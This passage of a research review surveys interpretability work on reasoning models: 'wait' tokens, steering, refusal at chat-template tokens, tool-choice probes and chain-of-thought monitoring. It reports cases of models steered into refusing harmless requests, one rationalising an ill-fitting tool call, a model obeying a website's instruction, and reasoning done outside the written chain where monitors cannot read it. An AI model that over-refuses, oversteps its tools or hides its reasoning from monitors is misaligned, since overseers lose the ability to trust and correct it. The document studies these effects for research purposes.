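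d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a stricter definition of hesitation. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on math, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o judge whether each of more than a million traces changed strategy partway through. Only about 6.3% did, and those traces were usually less accurate. They conclude that such shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, contrary to the popular view of them as "Aha!" moments. Their method counts a shift only if the trace contains certain cue words, so it may miss some. Their models also had at most 1,000 steps of training, so the 6.3% may not apply to models such as R1-1.5B, which writes "wait" in nearly every trace.

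Hwang and colleagues also found that the balance between words linked to right and wrong answers correlates with the model's stated confidence, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. These correlations appear to be calculated from only five or six points per model, presumably one for each level of confidence. Averages can correlate this strongly even when individual traces vary a lot.

The role of a "wait" also depends on its position in the trace. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising gradually. "Wait" tended to reopen or extend the reasoning before the jump, and mostly introduced a check of an answer the model already had after it. Someone reading the trace as it appears can't see the jump. In three other models, *Beyond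 the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were about as common after the model had committed to its answer as before.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a single trace containing 17 highlighted "Wait"s. Its scoring method rated the text around the first two as productive, but rated the text around the twelfth, where the model reread the question, as wasted.

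### Uncertainty at ordinary tokens

A model can be uncertain without writing a hesitation word. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06.

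Most tokens in a chain of thought have low entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens", because the reasoning can branch there. A fork can occur at a token with almost no content. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used repeated samples from GPT-3.5 and found single tokens, some of them just spaces, that greatly changed the rest of the text.

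*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes an error that followed a comma no reader would take for a warning. Llama 3.2 3B was solving a word problem about a birthday and had written "There are 4 friends". Its first choice for the next token was a comma, and it then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and got the right answer. This is one of three selected examples, and the change affected every token, so it doesn't prove that the comma caused the error.

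High entropy is also a poor guide to important decisions. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning, and many of the others reflect a choice between ways to phrase the same thing. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to go wrong at spikes in entropy, and that other continuations from the same point can still succeed. Both findings can be true if errors usually begin at spikes but most spikes are harmless.

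Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked when in a trace uncertainty is most useful for predicting failure. They summarised entropy and four related measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers, and compared it with one that used the whole trace. They distinguish two patterns:

- In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early. An early part of the trace predicts failure better than the whole, because later uncertainty only adds noise.
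- In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the whole trace predicts failure best.

Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. GPT-4o showed persistent uncertainty on MATH-500 and a weak form of committed failure on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but 14 of those successes were guaranteed. They classed a case as committed only if some early portion of the trace beat the whole trace, which is also what they predicted for committed cases. Choosing the best of several early portions also makes that result more likely. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

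In a committed failure, a model that has settled on a wrong answer may give the same answer every time and rarely write "wait". But Thoria and colleagues measured uncertainty over all tokens, so they didn't test whether hesitation words become rarer in these cases.

### Removing and forcing "wait"

If hesitation words only reflect a model's reasoning without affecting it, blocking them should leave accuracy unchanged. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including hesitation words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" and ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any". Chen and colleagues made such words less likely without banning them. In one of the tests in *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead added "wait" when a model finished early so that it had to continue.

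The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent. AIME and AMC are math competitions, and EMMA-mini tests reasoning about images.

| Change | Model | Test | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban 17 words | QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 71.3 | Wang, Feng and colleagues |
| Ban 17 words | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 68.0 | Wang, Feng and colleagues |
| Ban 17 words | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 → 96.0 | Wang, Feng and colleagues |
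| Ban 17 words | Kimi-VL | EMMA-mini | 34.8 → 27.5 | Wang, Feng and colleagues |
| Discourage such words | R1-1.5B, most likely token | MATH-500 | 67.0 → 76.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Discourage such words | R1-1.5B, random sampling | MATH-500 | 79.9 → 80.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Suppress five words linked to errors | R1-32B | average of three tests | 81.0 → 77.3 | Hwang and colleagues |
| Force "wait" | R1-7B | GPQA Diamond | 27.1 → 32.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
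| Force "wait" | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 44.0 → 40.1 | Zhu and colleagues |

Banning hesitation words made little difference to large text models' accuracy on math, although it shortened their traces by 13–31%. The AIME changes are too small to interpret, because with 30 problems and five runs, two percentage points are only three answers out of 150. On tests with images, accuracy usually fell, with the largest drop for Kimi-VL on EMMA-mini.

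R1-1.5B gained almost ten points with the penalty when it always took the most likely token, but the gain nearly vanished when it sampled at random, as reasoning models normally do. Always taking the most likely token can leave a model rechecking in a loop, and the penalty probably helped it get out of the loop.

The results for QwQ-32B appear to conflict. It did about as well without the 17 words, but Hwang and colleagues lowered its average accuracy from 74.7% to 70.1% by suppressing the words linked to its errors, which were "Alternatively", "This", "If", "In" and "The". Suppressing words as common as "The" and "In" causes problems unrelated to hesitation. The list for R1-32B included "Wait", but also "If" and "In", so its drop of 3.7 points is hard to attribute to hesitation words alone.

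Removing hesitation words doesn't stop a model from reconsidering either. When Chen and colleagues discouraged "wait" and "alternatively", the models made more use of other phrases for reconsidering, such as "let me double-check". Wang, Feng and colleagues describe a trace in which the model still checked its work twice after they had banned the usual words. These experiments show that models can often do without hesitation words, but not that they can do without reconsidering.

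Forcing a model to write "wait" makes it write much more text afterwards, so the effect of the word is hard to separate from the effect of the extra text. On MATH-500, forcing the word roughly doubled the length of R1-7B's answers, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,100, while accuracy rose only from 92.7% to 93.1%. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro got a larger gain, 8.4 points on MATH-500, by asking models to reconsider when their first answer had high entropy. The models made a second attempt with the first still in context, so the gain can't all be attributed to the wording of the request.

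### Hidden states just before hesitation

Zhu and colleagues compared hidden states at the token just before "wait", often a full stop, with hidden states at identical tokens that were not followed by reflection within the next 100 tokens. Because the tokens match, any difference must come from the context. In R1-1.5B, the two kinds of state formed separate groups about halfway through the layers.

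Some separation between the groups is inevitable, because the model has to produce "wait" from the state just before it. But Zhu and colleagues found that the direction separating the groups was quite different from the model's representation of the word "wait", so that direction may capture more than the choice of word.

They also found the separation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model R1-1.5B was made from, although it reflected in only 0.6% of its own answers. When they gave it R1-1.5B traces cut off just before the reflection, it reflected in 18.6% of cases. A model can therefore have internal states associated with reflection and still almost never reflect in its own answers.

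To test causal use, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average non-reflective state from the average reflective one and steered the model along the resulting direction $v$:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle$$

The term $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far the hidden state $h$ already points along $v$, so the change is larger when $h$ points further along $v$. A positive $\alpha$ encourages reflection and a negative one discourages it. On MATH-500, encouraging reflection raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.0% to 57.7%, whereas forcing the word "wait" had lowered it to 40.1%, so the gain evidently did not come from the word itself.

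Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for individual features that affect whether a model writes "wait". They applied a crosscoder, which describes two models' hidden states with one shared list of features, to an 8-billion-parameter R1 model and its base version. For each of 32,768 features, they estimated how much switching it off at the preceding token would change the probability of "wait". They then examined the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

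They steered the model with each of these features on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening features that promote "wait" often produced only long runs of the word. The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects. One made the model return to the start of the problem, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and a third made it bring up unrelated facts. A low probability of "wait" therefore doesn't mean that the model is about to continue its reasoning smoothly.

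A larger test used 100 MATH-500 problems, and the model originally scored 81% on them. Steering with three of the features left accuracy between 79% and 84%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Steering with the fourth, which promotes "wait", lowered accuracy to 61%. All four made the answers 21–45% longer. The features clearly affect the course of the reasoning, but these results are not evidence that they improve it.

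### Steering at step breaks

The double newline between steps also gives researchers a convenient place to intervene. The SEAL method of Chen and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model solves 1,000 training problems, and the researchers split its traces at every double newline.
2. A keyword search sorts the steps into three types. A step that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" is reflection. One that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions "another approach" is a transition. Everything else is execution, meaning ordinary progress on the problem.
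3. The researchers average the hidden states at the breaks, separately for execution ($\bar H_E$) and for reflection and transition together ($\bar H_{RT}$).
4. On new problems, they add the difference to the hidden state at each break:

$$\tilde H = H + \alpha\,(\bar H_E - \bar H_{RT})$$

This pushes the model towards execution. In a two-dimensional map of R1-1.5B's states at layer 20, execution steps hardly overlapped with reflection and transition steps, which were closer to each other. The paper describes the break as both the first token of a step and the end of one, so it is unclear whether these states contain information about the step just finished or the next one.

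When the model always chose the most likely token, SEAL raised R1-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0% and shortened its answers by 30%. With random sampling, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.6%, though the answers were still 26% shorter. The gain with random sampling was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where R1-7B rose from 49.7% to 56.3% even though the steering direction came from math problems. Steering away from execution lowered R1-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 65.0%.

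SEAL improved R1-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by discouraging reflection, but Zhu and colleagues raised the same model's score on the same test from 84.1% to 87.4% by encouraging it. The unsteered scores (79.9% with sampling for SEAL and 84.1% for Zhu and colleagues) differ by more than either gain, so the set-ups clearly weren't equivalent. Both groups also tried several steering strengths. The safest conclusion is that steering at or near these tokens controls how much the model reflects, and that the best amount of reflection depends on the model, the test and the length of answer allowed.

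### Detecting redundant reasoning

SEAL applies the same push at every break. A more selective method would intervene only after the model has solved the problem, so it would need a way to detect that point. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) marked the end of the first correct solution in each of 61 responses to MATH-500 problems. They then trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to distinguish the last 20 tokens before that point from the first 20 after it.

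| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words and two-word phrases only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Hidden states with word information removed | 84.6% |

The words predict slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%, but the hidden states hold much more information, and nearly all of it remains after removing what the words could predict. The probe might have learned to recognise the end of any solution, so the researchers also applied it after incorrect solutions, which tend to close with similar phrases. Its average score there was 0.36, compared with 0.80 after the first correct solution. In 11 traces where a wrong attempt came before a right one, a probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect endings ranked the correct one higher about 85% of the time. The sample is small, but comparing endings within the same trace rules out differences between problems as the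 explanation.

ROM turns this signal into a stopping rule. A small detector reads the hidden state at every token and estimates the probability that the reasoning has become redundant. When that probability passes 50%, the software goes back to the nearest newline or sentence end, discards what came after, and adds a cue for the final answer. Across five models and five tests, answers became 28–77% shorter, and accuracy stayed the same or rose in 22 of the 25 combinations. For two of the models, the researchers also cut traces at a fixed or random point while keeping the same share of the reasoning. Accuracy then fell by 5 to 20 points, so the timing of the cut matters, and the detector gets it roughly right.

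A detector like this can mistake a useful correction for pointless repetition. In almost all of the training traces, the first attempt was right, so the first version of the detector partly learned to treat any second attempt as redundant. It cut off 10 of 15 traces in which the model was about to correct a mistake. After the researchers added examples where a wrong attempt leads to a right one, it cut off only two.

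QwQ wrote the traces used to train the detectors, and each of the five models only read them. The detectors therefore learned to recognise a solved problem from the state of a model that hadn't written the solution, rather than to detect a model's decision to stop working. This may explain why the signal can be strong while the model keeps writing.

### Repeated and odd tokens

Some traces contain tokens that seem to have no purpose, such as "wait wait wait" or a phrase repeated many times. These may be left over from training, or may give the model useful extra steps of computation, as the filler dots did for DeepSeek V3.

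Training can easily leave such habits behind. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on a model to drop a harmless token. Wang, Feng and colleagues argue that it also fails to teach models when reflection is necessary, so they check too often. Troitskii and colleagues produced runs of "wait", which show that a strong tendency to write the word is enough to cause repetition. Baherwani and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment also suggests that training can leave a model with unhelpful habits, since the filler their model settled on gave it no lasting advantage.

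None of this rules out useful computation at repeated tokens in other models. A direct test would replace each run of repeated tokens with the same number of dots and, separately, delete it. If accuracy fell after deletion but not with dots, the benefit would come from the extra positions. If neither change affected accuracy, the run would not be contributing to it. Forcing the model to write "wait" can't settle the question, because the model then writes readable reasoning that could account for any gain.

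### Symptom, signal or imitation

The symptom account of human fillers fits several of these findings. Hesitation words are more common in failed traces, changes of strategy tend to accompany lower accuracy, and large text models often do about as well on math when they can't use these words. The account fits less well with the losses on tests with images and with the influence of "wait" on what the model writes next.

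These experiments didn't vary the expected reader, so they don't test the signal account. They do show that forcing a "wait" into a model's output makes the model continue and often recheck its work, so the word can act as an instruction to the model's later computation whether or not it informs a human reader.

Models can learn to write "wait" by imitation, which complicates both accounts. Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B with s1.1-32B, which has the same base model but learned to reason from only about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. The s1.1 model learned the word and roughly where to put it. Before the jump in the probability of the correct answer, it wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s as R1-32B, but each was only about a quarter as likely as R1-32B's to be followed by a large rise in that probability. In failed traces, where more hesitation would be expected, it wrote fewer than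 R1-32B.

A model trained in this way learns where another model hesitated, which may not be where it has difficulty itself. Although words such as "therefore" and "so" correlated with correct answers, suppressing them raised s1.1-32B's accuracy from 70.2% to 74.9%. Similar changes slightly lowered the other two models' scores. Hwang and colleagues take this to suggest that s1.1-32B had copied the style of reasoning without the underlying skill.

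Which words are linked to errors seems to depend more on a model's training than on its size. The words were nearly the same for the R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but differed among three 32-billion-parameter models with different training. This is a problem for tools that rely on a fixed list of words. *TrigReason* (2026), for example, pairs a small reasoning model with a larger one and uses hesitation words to detect when the small one is stuck. Its list comes from 960 traces by two small models on a single math competition. If those models were trained further on reasoning from another source, the same words could indicate quite different odds of being stuck.

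## Decisions readable at the markers around a reply

Before a chat model receives a question, the software adds template tokens, which are fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's. In Llama 3, the markers after a user's message close the message, label the next speaker as "assistant" and add a double newline. Like the filler dots, these markers are the same for every request, but their hidden states may still show what the model is about to do.

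The last marker is a natural place for a decision because it can attend to the whole request, and the model picks the first word of its reply from the hidden state there. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without written reasoning must choose between refusing and complying at this point, because its reply opens with something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can".

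### Summary, disposition or decision

A probe that predicts the model's behaviour from a marker could be detecting a summary of the prompt, a disposition or a decision. A summary describes the request, for example as dangerous, whatever the model then does. A disposition makes one outcome more likely but leaves room for later text or chance to change it, whereas a decision fixes the outcome.

Accurate prediction alone can't separate these. The model computes the state at the last marker before it samples any token, so that state depends only on the prompt. If a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, a probe that detects only danger will predict its refusals almost perfectly. Three tests would help tell them apart.

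| Test | Summary | Disposition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe unusual cases, such as a dangerous request that the model accepts | probe follows the type of request | probe follows the behaviour | probe follows the behaviour |
| Sample many replies to one prompt | no clear prediction | outcomes vary at a rate the probe can predict | outcome is nearly always the same |
| Swap the marker's state between two similar requests, one accepted and one refused | little change | the odds shift | outcome follows the swapped state |

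Swapping states between two requests is the most informative control, but only if the requests are of the same type. If one is dangerous and the other harmless, the swap transfers the model's summary of the request along with any decision. Researchers should also check how well a classifier can predict the behaviour from the prompt's text alone.

### Refusal at the template tokens

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, built steering vectors by contrasting models' states on harmful and harmless requests at each template token after the request. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one such vector that controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous". The vector came from a template token, but the researchers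 added it at every token, so the experiment doesn't show where refusal is determined.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions differ, which complicates the earlier idea of a single refusal direction. Safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering along the different directions still has much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with other features shaping the style of the refusal.

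In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the template's role more directly in six chat models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones with the same number of tokens and measured attention from the last position. With harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template. In one attention head of Llama 3 8B, it shifted from a noun in the request ("tea") to the word "assistant" in the template.

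The template could be just an attention sink, so Leong and colleagues also replaced the values that attention reads with those from the paired harmless request. They did this either at the request or at the template tokens before the last one, and used a probe at the last position to estimate whether the model would comply. Replacing the template's values in a few attention heads changed the estimate substantially. In most models, replacing the request's values had much less effect, however many heads they changed. An experiment with full replies also pointed to the template.

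The template tokens had gathered information from the request before the swap, so replacing the request's values blocked only the direct route from the request to the last position. The results therefore show that these models pass safety-relevant information mainly through the template, much as DeepSeek V3 passes numbers through filler dots. They don't show whether that information is a decision or a judgement about the request, because each swap paired a harmful request with a harmless one.

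### Judging a request harmful without refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used unusual cases to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, then compared the model's hidden states at two token positions with those from ordinary cases.

| Request | State at the last token of the request resembles | State at the last template token resembles |
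|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | harmful requests | accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | harmless requests | refused requests |

Between the end of the request and the end of the template, then, the state shifts from mostly reflecting what kind of request it is to mostly reflecting what the model will do. Both positions can attend to the entire request, so the shift isn't due to new information from the user. The researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, although removing them also makes the prompt unlike those used in chat training.

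Other work confirms that a model can represent harmfulness without refusing. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that a linear direction separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including models without chat training and versions altered to stop refusing. But such a direction may not capture harmfulness. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, probes of a model early in its training did much worse once the test removed wording that the harmful examples shared.

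Inserting the marker partway through a reply can also trigger an assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's reply into text the model was already writing. The states at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much better than the states at the surrounding words did, and the difference grew as the reply got longer. The inserted tokens apparently make the model assess the text so far as if it were about to start a new reply. A good signal at an inserted marker is therefore not evidence that the model had already made that assessment while writing the preceding words.

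### A choice or just the next word

At the last template token, a probe for refusal may only detect that the next word is "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a question to a harmless request that asked whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" or "No". Here "No", a word of refusal, means that the request is safe. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now represented the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

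A reader of the forum post objected that answering "No" is different from refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes whether the model will output refusal words, and left open whether models also represent the broader idea of declining. What Zhao and colleagues found at the last template token may therefore be little more than preparation for the first word of the reply.

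Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities inside written reasoning. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the model's state at the token just before it named a wrong candidate. They used only cases where the model had not yet named the right candidate but eventually did. A probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% by chance. A second probe, trained on the same states to identify the final answer, was right in only 22.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% by chance.

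When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, the order reversed, and the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Still, a probe for a decision should have to outperform a probe for the next word, and the two are hard to tell apart at the last marker of an ordinary chat model.

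Developers can instead train a model to output its choice as a token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that begin with a special token for refusing or responding. The refusal token's probability measures how likely the model is to refuse, and developers can set how high it must be before the software writes the token.

In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the reply opens with the refusal token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it opens with the response token and says Orwell wrote it in 1952. The model's state at the last marker is the same in both cases, so it held only a tendency, and the token written next determined the reply in this example. However, the model can also write a refusal token and then not refuse.

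### Refusals that form during reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses or complies with a request. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four such models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they sampled five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain, and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

In all four models, scores varied much less among replies that followed the same chain of reasoning than among all replies to the same request, so the models had not always decided before reasoning. For some requests, one chain led to refusal every time and another to compliance every time. No probe at the marker before the reasoning could predict which would happen, because the model's state there was identical in both cases. For other requests the models refused every time, which could reflect an early decision or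 reasoning that always reaches the same conclusion.

To find where the outcome forms, the researchers chose requests whose outcome depended strongly on the chain. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model continue ten times from each point. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the outcome was often clear after the first sentence. Two openings that restated the same request in nearly the same words could lead to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so both models may have learned these associations from it.

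In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome formed more gradually. These results show that the state at the first marker can be a tendency that a single sentence can reverse. They cover only requests chosen because their outcomes varied, so they don't show how often refusal generally depends on the reasoning.

### Tool choices before the first reasoning token

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about early decisions. They used linear probes to predict whether a reasoning model will use a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained the probes on states from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first reasoning token and at later points. The two tests, When2Call and BFCL, include requests that match an available tool and requests that don't.

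The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model uses a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test and above 0.90 in the fourth. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, AUROC fell, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the model's choice may have changed or the early probe may have been wrong.

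High scores are unsurprising if the prompt makes the right choice obvious. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and in half of the BFCL set the tools don't match the request. A probe could do well just by detecting whether the prompt includes a suitable tool. To show more than that, it would have to beat a classifier given only the text, or predict the model's choice when the model misjudges the tools.

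The researchers also tested whether the early states affect the choice to use a tool, by steering the models towards or away from using one with a vector built from those states. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 new examples in which the strongest steering setting reversed the choice.

| Model | Test | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
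| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

In a control test, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices. The effect is therefore specific to the tool direction, but it doesn't show that the marker holds a decision. The steering continued while the models wrote, so it could have worked by changing their reasoning. This would explain why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned, since the steering could affect each additional token.

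The direction may also represent whether a suitable tool exists. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it argued that the user must have wanted to set the volume, and set it to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalising a choice made in advance. But the steering may instead have made the tool look suitable, and the model then reasoned from that false impression. Asking the steered model whether any tool fits the request would help distinguish these explanations, much as Zhao and colleagues' added question did for harmfulness.

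*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies a similar method to yes-or-no questions, probing the model's state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It randomises which option letter means "yes", so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model will write.

How early a decision can be read depends on the task. A prompt can largely settle whether to call a weather service, but a model usually has to work out a sum. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen 2.5 models after the first step of a school math problem and asked for the answer. At that point, the models could answer fewer than 4% of the problems they eventually got right. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B reached the right answer 98.7% of the time, but a probe on the prompt found that answer no more often than chance. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain,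 also found that the decision forms late in the reasoning.

### Deception and emotion

Markers would be a useful place to detect an intention to deceive, because a monitor could read them before the model wrote anything. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) forecasts a reasoning model's final behaviour from hidden states in the prompt and chain of thought, partly to guard against deceptive reasoning. But its probes combine information from all the tokens so far, so they can't show what the marker alone contributes.

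A probe for deception or emotion at a single marker would need the same controls as one for refusal. It could detect deception when a user asks for a liar's speech, even if the model has no intention of misleading the user, and it could detect sadness in a grieving user's message, whatever tone the model then adopts. The cleanest test for deception would compare cases where the model lies with cases where it tells the truth, using the same instructions and question. If the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth on an identical prompt, its state before the first token of the reply can't distinguish the two, so the probe has to be applied to later tokens as well.

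### End-of-thinking markers that don't end the thinking

Reasoning models normally write a special marker to end their reasoning before they reply. Some methods for saving computation insert this marker early, once the model seems confident of its answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on four models and found that the models often kept reasoning in the reply, then wrote the marker again themselves. The table shows how often a second marker appeared, averaged over five tests.

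| Model | DEER method | DynaSoR method |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. In R1-14B it contained nearly all of the "wait"s, and it tended to be longer when the inserted marker had cut off more reasoning. On MATH-500, R1-14B never wrote a second marker after ending its reasoning naturally, but did so in about 40% of cases where the insertion had removed at least 90% of the reasoning. The model writes a natural marker when it has finished reasoning, so the difference may be due partly to unfinished reasoning and not only to whether the model wrote the marker itself.

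Koh and colleagues then increased the attention that later tokens paid to the inserted marker. This made second markers rarer and replies shorter, but the same increase for other tokens, including the one just before the marker, didn't have this effect. Whether the model switches from reasoning to answering therefore depends partly on how much later tokens attend to the marker, not just on whether it is in the text.

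The extra reasoning was sometimes useful. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-14B had resumed its reasoning, the added attention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the other 401 rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the overall score hardly changed.

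## What this means for monitoring chains of thought

R1-14B continued reasoning in its reply, which a monitor would miss if it stopped at the end-of-thinking marker but would catch if it also read the reply. Reasoning that a model never writes down is harder to monitor, and the filler experiments are evidence that some models do a little of it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to reveal misconduct. The first, necessity, is that a model has to write down intermediate results on a hard enough task, because text is the only route from its late layers back to its early ones. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their thoughts even when they don't have to. Some have stated outright that "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues trust propensity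 less, because a model could lose the habit in training or override it.

Developers also usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not its chain of thought, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the chain.

### How well monitors do when they read the chain

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers planted a hint and asked whether a monitor could tell from the chain that the hint had changed the answer. In others, a math problem could be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor had to work out which ones the model had used. A third group checked whether the monitor could spot behaviour such as cheating on a coding task. The score multiplies two rates:

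$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR (true positive rate) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and TNR (true negative rate) is the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the first group and clears 80% of the second scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

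In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Chains from models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. The weakest result was very low monitorability in a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is flattering the user.

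OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, and could be nearly as capable, but it used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model size only once, and the medium model's results didn't fit the pattern of the others.

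Using chain length as a rough guide to monitorability assumes that longer chains contain more words about the task. But a hundred filler dots make the output longer and give the monitor nothing to read. DeepSeek V3 retrieved atomic numbers at such dots, and only a decoder with access to its hidden states could recover them. Leaving non-content tokens out of the count would therefore make chain length a better guide.

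### No-CoT accuracy as a limit on unwritten work

If a model can solve a kind of problem when it has to answer immediately, its chain of thought could leave out that work entirely, but if it can only solve the problem by writing first, some of the work must pass through the text. Accuracy without a chain of thought (no-CoT accuracy) therefore estimates how hard a piece of reasoning can be before the model has to write some of it down.

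Filler or a repeated question raises some models' scores, so a test that uses neither will underestimate what those models can do. A safety test should use whichever works best for the model being tested.

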